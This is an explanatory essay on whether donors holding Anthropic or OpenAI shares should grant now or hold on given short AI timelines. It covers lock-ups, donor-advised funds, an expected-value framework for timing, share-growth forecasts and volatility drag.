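# When should donors turn AI-lab shares into grants? Giving now versus holding on, if transformative AI may come soon

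## What choice does a donor with AI-lab shares face?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Philanthropy funds much of this work, and much of its potential future funding is tied up in the companies that build those systems. The main examples of these companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Lab equity means shares in one of these companies, or rights to shares, such as stock options.

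Someone who owns lab equity and means to give it away has to decide when. So far waiting has paid. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market that November. A donor who sold in February and gave the proceeds away immediately funded work nine months sooner, but with only slightly more than a quarter of the money the same shares would have fetched at the listing price. (The company issued new shares in between, so its share price rose by less than its valuation.) The shares may fall over the next nine months.

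Donors to many causes face some version of this trade-off, but it is sharper for AI safety because there may be a deadline, the arrival of transformative AI. This means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) popularised the term in 2016 to discuss AI's consequences without first settling what counts as human-level intelligence. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives, and short timelines mean a few years. If it arrives in 2029, a 2028 grant to a research group that needs two years to hire people and produce results will come too late to affect the transition. If it arrives in 2045, a donor who gave everything away in 2026 may have given up many years of investment growth and of learning which grants work.

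### Selling, committing and granting

Cashing out AI-lab shares and giving the money away involves three decisions, which a donor can make years apart.

Selling means exchanging the shares for cash or other investments, so that the company's performance no longer affects how much the donor has to give. Shareholders can also sell without giving anything to charity. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell.

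Committing assets means putting them where the donor cannot legally take them back. In the United States, that is usually a 501(c)(3), the legal form of most American charities. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, and in exchange the law limits how much it may lobby and bars it from election campaigns. A donor who gives it shares held for more than a year can generally deduct their full market value, within yearly limits, and owes no capital-gains tax on their growth, which saves a lot of money if the shares have risen many times over.

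Many donors use a donor-advised fund (DAF) to commit money before they know which charities should have it. A DAF is a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation, which is itself a 501(c)(3). The donor cannot take assets back out, but can advise on grants at any later time, and sponsors normally follow the advice. The donor takes the tax deduction in the year of the contribution, whenever the grants are made.

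Some AI safety donors also want to fund lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. Money already in a DAF is therefore poorly suited to political advocacy, and a donor who expects to want that option has a reason to keep some wealth uncommitted.

Granting means getting money to an organisation that will spend it on salaries, computing or whatever else the work needs. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, stressed that this is hard and "not an automatic step" in an interview for *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

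Suppose an engineer moves 1,000 Anthropic shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF). At the listing price of $83, the account holds $83,000. The engineer has committed that wealth to charity and can never spend it on a house. But the account still holds Anthropic stock, so if the price halves, charity gets $41,500. The engineer also hasn't made a grant, so the money isn't funding any research yet. The sponsor could sell the stock next week and leave the proceeds in bonds for a decade without making one. Alternatively, the engineer could have sold the shares privately and kept the cash uncommitted, or given them directly to a research nonprofit, which would then have had to choose when to sell. Committing, selling and granting are separate decisions, except that a grant always commits the money.

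Donors should treat selling shares, committing the money and granting it as separate decisions because the reasons for each are different. A donor who fears a crash in AI stocks has a reason to sell, but not yet a reason to grant, because the proceeds could sit safely in a donor-advised fund (DAF). Someone who worries about becoming less generous with age has a reason to commit the money. Many AI safety donors have ties to the effective altruism movement, and Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, told Transformer that such "value drift" had already happened to some of its leading figures. But the date of the grant should depend on when a safety organisation can best use the money, and neither worry helps much in judging that.

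The decisions do constrain each other in one way, because a donor cannot grant money and also keep it invested in the shares. An early grant costs whatever the shares would have earned, so a donor who expects large gains will find early grants expensive, even for work that looks urgent.

### Who holds the shares

The largest individual fortunes belong to Anthropic's seven co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found from the company's listing documents that each holds about 240 million shares. Together they hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, worth about $140 billion at the listing price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion.

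The co-founders pledged a fraction of their shares, so the pledge's dollar value has changed a great deal. In March 2026, Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion, using an outside estimate of their stakes. In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its figure on the filed share counts and the latest private price. The November listing added about $30 billion more.

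The pledge is also only a statement of intent. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in its filing with the US securities regulator, called the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and left the timing, amounts and recipients open. In the terms used above, a co-founder who has pledged has not yet sold, committed or granted any shares.

Anthropic's co-founders have little need to hold on to their stock to keep control of the company. A special share gives them jointly 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, though a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. Each co-founder keeps a say in how the special share is voted as long as they retain at least 2% of the ordinary Class A stock they held at the listing. As Sataua points out, a co-founder could therefore give away 98% of that stock without losing any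 influence over the special share's vote.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees together hold more than the founders do. Their shares were worth $232 billion after the listing, according to reports collected by Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. About half of the staff take part in a programme under which the company matches the shares they donate. The company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each donated by newer employees. Canelakes relays TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95.

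A match that generous gives an employee a strong reason to commit shares, but no comparable reason to grant them quickly. Anthropic works with DAF providers, and US law sets no minimum that a DAF must pay out each year, so an employee can collect the match and leave the shares in an account indefinitely. Not all of the money will go to AI safety. Pollard found that charities in global health and animal welfare are also preparing to receive some of it.

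Anthropic itself has set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and contributed 846.8 million shares to it, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The shares were 5% of the company, counting every option and other right to shares. According to the fund's announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic's board may contribute a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price. If so, the first 50% rise would take the shares to about $124.50.

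The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose that form over a 501(c)(3) so that it could switch between kinds of giving, but it ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Unlike an employee who has given shares to a DAF, Anthropic still owns the entity that holds the shares it contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how binding its commitments are until it publishes the governance rules it has promised. It has announced no timetable for paying the money out.

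Anthropic's smaller gifts show that much less may have been granted than pledged. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation, for local nonprofits through 2027. When Canelakes wrote later that month, the first $500,000, or 1% of the total, had gone to a food bank, a shelter and two other recipients.

OpenAI's shares raise the same questions in a different legal setting. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held about 26% of it after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Both figures have changed since, because OpenAI has raised more capital. The foundation is a charity, so its stake is already committed to charitable use, and its board only has to decide when to sell and when to grant.

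Early investors also hold lab shares, and several of them were funding AI safety before those shares were worth much. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and has supported safety research for well over a decade. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested early. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, and a spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally. Like the engineer with the DAF, but on a much larger scale, they have committed their stake, but the transfer did not itself sell or grant any of it.

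### When the shares can move

Most of these holders cannot sell yet. After a stock-market listing, existing owners usually face a lock-up, a period when they may not sell, to keep insiders from flooding the market with shares. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and trading began the next day. Most existing holders are locked up for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though this could end sooner, after the company reports first-quarter results. The co-founders are locked up for up to 365 days, but their lock-up could end early after third-quarter results, and they may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

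Within those limits the prospectus lets shares out in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the amounts, each of them a maximum:

| Date | Shares that may come free |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million, held by staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
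| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion |
| After later results | further batches, roughly every two weeks after each report, until no shares remain locked |

Employees could sell only part of their holdings in the first release, in November. An amended filing of 10 November capped that release at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If 315 million shares is that tenth, the whole group holds a little over 3 billion, worth about $260 billion at the listing price. That is reasonably consistent with the $232 billion reported for current employees alone. The releases from December to February cover other restricted shares and have their own caps and conditions.

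Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor gift the bulk of their shares until spring. The ban on gifts also prevents them from moving those shares into a DAF now and selling them there. These employees therefore have to wait until 2027 to make all three decisions for most of their holdings.

How much the delay matters depends on the donor's timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI in twenty years loses almost nothing by waiting until May, but for a co-founder who expects it in three years, a third of the remaining time could pass before most of the pledged shares can be moved. The lock-up sets only the earliest date for a grant, so donors could wait much longer, since no rule sets a deadline for granting shares once they are in a DAF.

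## How can a grant now be compared with a grant later?

No rule fixes the date of a grant, so a donor needs a way to tell whether a later grant would do more good than one made today. For example, a donor with $1,000 of lab shares could grant that $1,000 this month or hold the shares and grant later.

Let G be the factor by which the shares grow before the donor grants them. If $1,000 of shares doubles, G is 2 and the later grant is $2,000.

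A dollar given later does v times as much good as a dollar given now, where v may be above or below 1. Better knowledge of what works raises v. It falls if time is short or if other donors have already funded the best projects. Suppose $1,000 of shares doubles to $2,000 and v is 0.4. The later grant then does as much good as $800 given at once, so the donor has lost a fifth of the impact by waiting.

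Let S equal 1 if the donor makes the later grant and it still matters, and 0 otherwise. Donors can lose the money, spend it on themselves or stop caring about the cause, and a donor-advised fund (DAF) removes most of that risk. A DAF doesn't help if the grant goes out on schedule but can no longer change anything, because a catastrophe has happened or the AI transition is over. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the moment when runaway AI progress transforms the world.

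For each dollar the donor could grant now, waiting does S × G × v times as much good as granting it now. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the donor has to use the expected value, which is found by multiplying the product in each possible future by that future's probability and adding up the results. **Waiting is better only if the expected value of S × G × v exceeds 1**.

MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* compares two donors. One gives away $100,000 over a lifetime. The other saves and gives $110,000 at the end, but has a 1% chance of using up the money in an emergency first. The saver's expected gift is 0.99 × $110,000, or $108,900. Here G is 1.1, the average of S is 0.99 and v is 1, so saving is better by about 9%.

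Break-even growth is the factor by which the shares must grow for a later grant to do as much good as a grant now. When v is known and the later grant is certain, it is 1/v, so a donor who thinks a later dollar will do half as much good as a dollar now (v = 0.5) needs the shares to double. If there is also a 20% chance, independent of the share price, that the grant never happens or no longer matters, the shares must grow to 2.5 times their current value, which is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5).

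The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruism groups for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). The median group valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. That is a break-even growth of 1.14 a year, or 14%, about twice the 7% real return that MacAskill gives for the American stock market over the past century. But the groups were valuing money they hoped to receive themselves, which may have made them impatient.

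MacAskill suspects that the amount of money is the least important part of the comparison, although it gets the most attention. Thirty years at 7% multiplies a donation about 7.5 times, but one way of saving lives can be hundreds of times cheaper than another. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also found in *Investing to Give* that the difference in cost-effectiveness was the most important argument for waiting, and the most uncertain. Both analyses were about ordinary investments, but Anthropic's valuation nearly quadrupled in nine months of 2026, so G is important for a donor with lab shares.

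### Why averages mislead

It is tempting to estimate the average growth of the shares, estimate the average worth of a later dollar, and multiply. This can give the wrong answer even when both averages are right. Consider three invented futures, with S taken as 1 in all of them:

| Future | Probability | Growth of the shares (G) | Worth of a later dollar (v) | G × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 40% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
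| Slow AI progress | 40% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Crash in AI shares | 20% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

In the fast future the shares rise sharply, but little time is left to use the money and many other donors have become rich too. In the crash the safety field is short of funds, so each dollar achieves slightly more than it would today.

The correct calculation averages the last column, which gives 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.69. Waiting would therefore do nearly a third less good than giving now, so the donor should give now. Multiplying average growth (2.66) by the average worth of a later dollar (0.56) gives 1.49, which would wrongly favor waiting.

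The shortcut fails because three quarters of the expected money comes in the fast future, where a dollar does a tenth as much good. If the donor weights each future by how much money they would have in it, the average later dollar is worth 0.26 instead of 0.56. The shares must therefore grow about 3.8 times on average to break even, rather than the 1.8 times the shortcut gives. This assumes that the extra growth raises the shares by the same proportion in every future. The shortcut leaves out the covariance between G and v, which is negative here. Whether real lab shares behave like this is an empirical question.

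If a dollar in the fast future does half as much good as a dollar today, instead of a tenth, the correct expectation rises from 0.69 to 1.49, and waiting is better than giving now. (The shortcut gave the same figure earlier only by coincidence.) Waiting becomes the better choice once the value of a dollar in the fast future passes about 0.25. Raising v by 0.1 in the fast future adds 0.2 to the expectation, compared with 0.06 in the slow future and less than 0.01 in the crash.

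Much depends on what money can do if AI comes fast, and people who have thought hard about this disagree widely. MacAskill has more recently argued that large donors should keep most of their money for an intelligence explosion, when they could pay for AI labour instead of human labour. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes much faster. His draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The funding platform Manifund put the figure at 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*.

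Manifund's reply gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all giving this year. If the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, the $10 billion will be only about 1% of annual giving, which will have reached a trillion dollars because the other donors own AI shares too. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of total giving, then G is 10 and v is 0.002, so waiting does a fiftieth as much good. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of proportionality, and a much larger field might also have much more worth funding. The example also assumes that, even before the tenfold growth, other donors would give $100 billion a year, so each year's giving would be close to the entire pledge of Anthropic's co-founders.

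*If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, a 2019 post, made an earlier argument for waiting that left out v. It argued that if AGI (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) arrived gradually, AI companies would earn their investors outsized returns, which altruists could give away later. A commenter pointed out that this assumed donors could use the larger sum well enough to make up for the good they had forgone by waiting. If the economy took four years to double and then doubled again in one, a donor might end up with twice the money and only a year or two to spend it. The post's author called this a good point, and wrote two years later that they now felt confident of using the gains well, but gave no reason.

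### Selling without granting

A donor can also sell the shares, invest the proceeds in something else, and grant later. Let R be the growth of that new investment. Granting now scores 1, holding the shares scores the expected value of S × G × v, and selling to reinvest scores the expected value of S × R × v. The donor should pick the option with the highest score.

Suppose the replacement investment grows by 10% in all three invented futures. With the original numbers, selling to reinvest scores 0.62, worse than holding the shares (0.69) and much worse than granting now. But suppose a later dollar is worth 1 in the slow future, and 3 in the crash because other AI safety donors have lost their fortunes and good organisations are closing. Then selling to reinvest scores 1.14, compared with 1 for granting now and 0.98 for holding, so the donor should sell the shares, reinvest the money and grant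 it later. This only works if the replacement keeps its value in an AI crash, and a fund full of other technology stocks might not.

Holding shares in a single company while waiting is also riskier than holding a broad fund. *Most donors get risk wrong* cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of some 26,000 American stocks since 1926, which found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills and that the most common outcome was a complete loss. Most of those companies were nothing like Anthropic, so the study can't provide a value for G, but it is a reason to take the table's crash row seriously.

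Tax affects the comparison too, because a donor who sells privately instead of through a DAF can reinvest only what is left after capital-gains tax.

For large donors, the rule applies to the next dollar rather than the whole fortune. The best projects can use only so much money this year, so each further grant does a little less good. A donor with billions might therefore find it better to grant the first hundred million now and hold the rest.

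### What a year of learning is worth

One reason to wait is that donors will know more later. In an online discussion about selling lab shares, one participant gave an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the donor's favourite project is X, and $1 for X now does as much good as $1.70 for X in a year. If the donor could only ever fund X, the shares would have to return more than 70% over the year to justify waiting.

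But a donor who still has the money in a year can fund something else. The participant judged that this freedom made $1.40 of unrestricted money in a year as good as $1.70 that had to go to X, so the required return drops to 40%.

In the notation above, flexibility raises v from 0.59 to 0.71, about 21%. This premium is right for a donor who sees a 21% chance of finding, within the year, a grant twice as good as X. A donor who sees only a 5% chance should want a return of about 62%. Even 40% is a lot to require every year, because over three years it multiplies the money by 2.7, and 70% multiplies it by 4.9.

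In the same discussion, a donor had lost flexibility by putting a good part of their wealth into a DAF a year earlier. They had since concluded that the best opportunities were not 501(c)(3) charities, so the money could not reach them. Someone replied that this case instead supported granting sooner, because the DAF had let the donor postpone the choice, and seriously trying to make a grant that year might have revealed these political opportunities in time.

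Others argued more generally that donors learn mostly from what the field does in the meantime, and that the field does more if it has funding. People other than the donor also learn from a grant. In its reply to MacAskill, Manifund adds that giving more now lets funders see what worked and adjust, and that scaling up from small grants to huge ones takes practice.

For donors with short timelines, the strongest objection to waiting to learn more seems to be that new projects run out of time. By the time a donor knows which research group to back, the group may have no time to hire anyone. Donors can nearly always expect to know more next year, so by this reasoning they would delay every year until it is too late, unless they also count what is lost with each year of delay. The 70% figure includes that loss, which is why the example still sets a demanding bar.

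*The best reason to give later* (Christiano, 2013) accepts that learning comes mainly from current activity but still favours delaying most giving. It argues that a small fraction of what donors fund produces most of the learning, so they should fund that part immediately and save the rest. This seems right, though incomplete, and it means that the prospect of learning more is a poor reason to postpone a grant whose purpose is to find things out.

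The value of waiting also depends on how long the donor can wait. MacAskill describes a strategy called "watch then pounce". In one example, the best grant today is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new opportunity worth 2 appears, and if it doesn't, the best available grant gets 20% worse. After seven years the chance that something has appeared is 52%, so waiting is worth at least 0.52 × 2, or 1.04, even with no investment growth. If the donor has only three years, the chance falls to 27%, and if nothing appears the donor has to settle for a grant worth 0.51. Waiting is then worth about 0.92, so the investment must grow by at least 9% over the three years for the donor to break even.

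### The older debate

Donors were debating whether to give now or later long before any of them held shares in Anthropic. *Giving now vs. later* (Wise, 2013) collected the usual reasons to give now (people may become less altruistic with age, and giving encourages others to give) and to wait (investments grow and evidence improves). In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018), the economist Philip Trammell argued that, setting learning aside, a donor should compare the interest rate with the rate at which doing good becomes more expensive. Trammell thought, though, that learning "should swamp all else".

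In *If More Now, Less Later*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson favoured investing first and thought donors could start learning from their gifts when they were older. He allowed an exception for people who believe they live in an unusual time of great need or danger. Donors who expect transformative AI within a few years believe this, and they can't count on having decades to start learning.

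*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. It is relevant to grants because grants mostly pay for labour. Ord's main reason for delay is nearsightedness: the further off a danger is, the more likely today's work on it is to address the wrong problem. But changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, skills and organisations built early are useful for longer, and early recruits go on to recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at once can't make up for a late start.

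Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If so, v can vary widely between projects in the same field. A donor in 2014 might have put it above 10 for a technical project and far below 1 for a recruitment programme, and so had good reason to fund the recruitment then and save the research money for later.

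Those guesses assumed a long wait. Ord worked from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and from a subgroup of leading researchers who said 2050. Those dates were 25 to 35 years away. A donor who now expects transformative AI in three years can see the problem much more clearly than Ord could, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to put off technical research. Recruitment also has less time to have an effect, and a programme that takes five years to produce experienced researchers would be too late.

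## How far might the shares rise or fall?

Comparing a grant now with a grant later requires a figure for G, the growth of the shares before the donor grants them. Anthropic's recent history supports an optimistic figure. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in late May, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion, and then to about $1.5 trillion at the November listing. Growth had slowed by the listing, as the valuation rose by a factor of 2.5 between February and May and by a factor of 1.6 in the nearly six months after that.

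Anthropic's employees mostly kept their shares in the 2026 staff sale, so buyers could not get all they wanted. An employee who sold at the price reported by Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) gave up a gain of roughly 3.5 times by the listing, allowing for the new shares issued in later fundraisings. The staff's confidence is some evidence of further growth, since they know the company best, but people who join an AI company tend to believe in it already.

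### A forecast of twentyfold growth

An online post written between the May fundraising and the listing estimates much larger gains. Its author estimates that AI companies make up 4% of the world's wealth today and expects them to reach 60% by the time superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives. Someone who holds an average mix of AI shares would then own 15 times their current fraction of the world's wealth. The author expects Anthropic alone to grow from just under 0.3% of the world's wealth to 13%, a rise of about 43 times, and halves that to about 22 times to account for dilution.

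Dilution happens when a company issues new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. Someone with one of a company's 100 shares owns 1% of it, but if the company issues another 100 to investors and staff, that person owns 0.5%. This doesn't necessarily make the owner poorer, because new investors pay for their shares and the company keeps the cash. But the company's valuation rises faster than the price of each share, so a forecast of the valuation overstates what a shareholder will gain.

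By Anthropic's own figures, dilution shrank an existing holder's percentage stake by about 6% in under five months. Canelakes reports that the 846.8 million shares in the company's Public Benefit Fund were 5% of the total on 30 June, which implies about 16.9 billion shares, counting options. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18.1 billion.

These share counts also show how much of the forecast gain has already happened. With 16.9 billion shares, the May valuation was about $57 a share, and the listing price of $83 was 1.46 times that. If the post's 0.3% describes the May valuation, a 22-fold gain from May is a 15-fold gain from the listing. By the morning of 4 December the price had reached twice its May level, so the remaining gain would be about 11-fold.

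The answer is sensitive to the estimate of world wealth. If $965 billion is 0.3% of the total, the total is about $320 trillion. If the total is actually 50% higher, at about $480 trillion, Anthropic started from a smaller fraction of it, and the gain left at the listing was about 22 times after all.

The date of the gain matters as much as its size. Growing 15-fold takes 72% a year over five years, but only 31% a year over ten. In the earlier example, a donor who could fund only one project needed a return of 70% a year to justify waiting. A 15-fold gain would clear that bar if it came within about five years, and fail it if it took ten. (The post measures fractions of world wealth, so gains in dollars would be larger if the world as a whole became richer.)

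### What would have to be true

If most other investors believed this arithmetic, they would already have bid the price up. Suppose the shares will either grow 15-fold or become worthless, and buyers want to double their money on average. They would pay the listing price if they gave the 15-fold outcome a 13% chance. A donor who expects much more than a doubling needs a reason to give that outcome a higher chance than other investors do.

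The usual reason is that most investors still don't take transformative AI seriously. Betting that they are wrong has made money so far, but each rise in the price leaves less to gain from that bet. Optimistic analysts also expect much smaller gains. Three brokers began covering the stock favourably in November, with price targets of up to $150, or 1.8 times the listing price, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

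AI could also transform the economy while earning little for shareholders in today's AI companies, if low prices pass the gains on to customers. 赵's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, reported record-low prices for Anthropic's tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Meta, Google and the makers of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were selling at deep discounts. Customers were using more AI, but their spending on it was flat at best.

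Some of the eventual winners may also be private companies that ordinary investors cannot buy until most of the growth is over. In the forecast, Anthropic's shares gain about 1.4 times as much as AI shares on average, so Anthropic would have to outgrow its rivals. AI companies could reach 60% of world wealth even if Anthropic does not outgrow them.

If they did reach 60%, governments would have strong reasons to take a large part of it, through taxes or seizure. The post's calculation leaves out expropriation. A donor who sees a 50% chance that governments take 80% of the gains should cut the expected multiple by 40%, from 15 to 9. A donor-advised fund (DAF) would help little, because it spares the donor capital-gains tax but cannot shield the company from a tax on its profits or nationalisation.

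Finally, shares have value only if courts enforce the owner's claim and the company eventually pays its owners. Nobody knows whether either condition would hold after transformative AI. Outside shareholders in Anthropic have almost no control over the company, and the law requires its directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The company also warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*), and shares would be worth nothing to a charity after an existential catastrophe.

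A donor can avoid much of this by selling before transformative AI arrives, if share prices already reflect the gains by then. In an online debate about AI shares, one commenter expected prices to soar only a few months before disaster, which would leave very little time to sell and make useful grants.

### The price since the listing

The shares have swung widely in their first weeks of trading. The prices below come from Canelakes; *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 快科技; and *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a market report by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

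| Date (2026) | Price | Change from the $83 listing price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | +6% |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

The stock fell 21% in its first three sessions, from $111.50 to $87.64. It reached its low two days later, then rose 64% by 3 December. A donor who held 1,000 shares in a DAF and could sell at any time would have had $73,850 for grants at the low and $121,040 eight days later, though the usefulness of the grants had not changed.

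Few shares are available to trade, so modest buying or selling can move the price a lot. The company and its existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares in the listing, about 6% of the total. The lock-up releases scheduled between 15 December and 2 February could free up to 1.3 billion more. Investors know this timetable, so the price may already reflect it. But most employees cannot sell at today's price, and they don't know what price they will get in the spring.

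Part of the movement came from the wider market. Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the stock as a proxy for AI investments, and a broad sell-off in technology shares hurt it in its first week. But Anthropic fell 1.4% on 23 November, even as the Nasdaq jumped about 6% after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. Someone who owns only Anthropic shares is exposed both to the risks of the whole AI industry and to those of a single company.

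A bad first week is a poor guide to how shares will do in the long run. In 2026, SpaceX shares fell below their listing price after about a month. Facebook's did so on their second day of trading in 2012, but later rose many times over.

News reports of the company's market value need careful reading because they may leave out options and other rights to shares that staff have not yet turned into stock. Tangermann's figure of just over $1.3 trillion, at a price of about $97, leaves these out. The measure that includes them gave about $1.5 trillion at a price of only $83.

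### Slower growth and large commitments

At the listing price, investors were paying about 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous year. If sales quadrupled and investors then paid 10 times sales, the company would still be worth $1.5 trillion. For the shares to rise several-fold, sales would have to grow by much more than that, or investors would have to keep paying an unusually high price relative to sales.

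Anthropic's sales have grown very fast, but growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, put revenue at $4.8 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. By these figures, quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third.

Monthly growth looks worse. Revenue grew about 33% a month from the end of 2025 to July, according to a calculation that 赵 relays, but only 3% to 7% a month in August and September. Those monthly figures are inferred from the quarterly total and from a July figure that the company quoted as an annual rate, so they could be some way off.

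The amended filing of 2 November confirmed the slowdown. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Similarly, about $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in 2025 came from charges related to financing, and the operating loss was a little over $8 billion.

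Anthropic's promised spending is a more serious risk to shareholders than those accounting losses. The November filing disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. An earlier confidential filing had put the figure at $518 billion or more over ten years, about 80% of it impossible to cancel. These contracts secure computing power that competitors may struggle to get if demand keeps growing quickly. But if growth slows, Anthropic will still owe most of the money, and shareholders are paid only after the suppliers.

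### The odds for a single share

Bessembinder's study of American stocks also found that **4% of companies account for the market's entire net gain**, or roughly 1,000 of 26,000. The rest together did no better than short-term government debt.

Stocks were still a good investment on average, because those few winners made up for the rest. Investors in a broad fund automatically owned the winners, but an investor in one company probably didn't.

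Many of the stocks that went to zero were those of small companies, while Anthropic is already one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its size makes a complete loss in the next few years less likely but also makes another 15-fold gain harder.

Nvidia has been among the best investments of the AI boom, yet it lost more than half its value in both 2018 and 2022. One 2024 essay used the price of options on Nvidia's stock to estimate a 15% chance that the stock would halve within a year. A commenter who calculated the odds from option prices differently got about 5%. The essay's author had about half of their stock holdings in AI companies, and thought that a single year in which AI revenue didn't double could set off a crash.

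The collapse of FTX in 2022 shows how a fall can hurt grantees. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the largest donors in effective altruism. When it failed that November, the staff of its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably never arrive. Some organisations had already planned around that money, and others feared that the bankruptcy estate would demand back what they had received. FTX's failure involved fraud, but an honest company's share price can also fall so far that a donor can't keep their promises. Grantees can protect themselves by keeping reserves and by waiting to hire until they have the money. A donor who promises a three-year grant can sell enough shares at the start to cover it.

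### Volatility drag

Large swings reduce what an investor typically ends up with, even if they leave the average return unchanged. For example, two investments could both return 20% a year on average. One gains either 10% or 30% each year, with equal chances. The other either doubles or loses 60% each year, also with equal chances.

After ten years, both investments turn $1,000 into about $6,200 on average. But in a typical decade, with five good years and five bad ones, the steady investment turns $1,000 into about $5,980, while the wild one leaves about $330. A good year and a bad year together multiply the wild investment by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, a loss of one fifth. This gap between average and typical growth is called volatility drag.

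The wild investment has 1,024 equally likely sequences of good and bad years, and nearly half of its average comes from the 11 sequences with at least nine good years. In 62% of the sequences, the investor ends with less than they started with.

A stock's typical yearly growth is roughly its average return minus half the square of its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. At 60% volatility, the figure that Nvidia's options implied in 2024, the amount subtracted is 0.5 × 0.6², or 18 percentage points a year. A stock with that volatility and an average return of 20% would typically grow by only about 2% a year.

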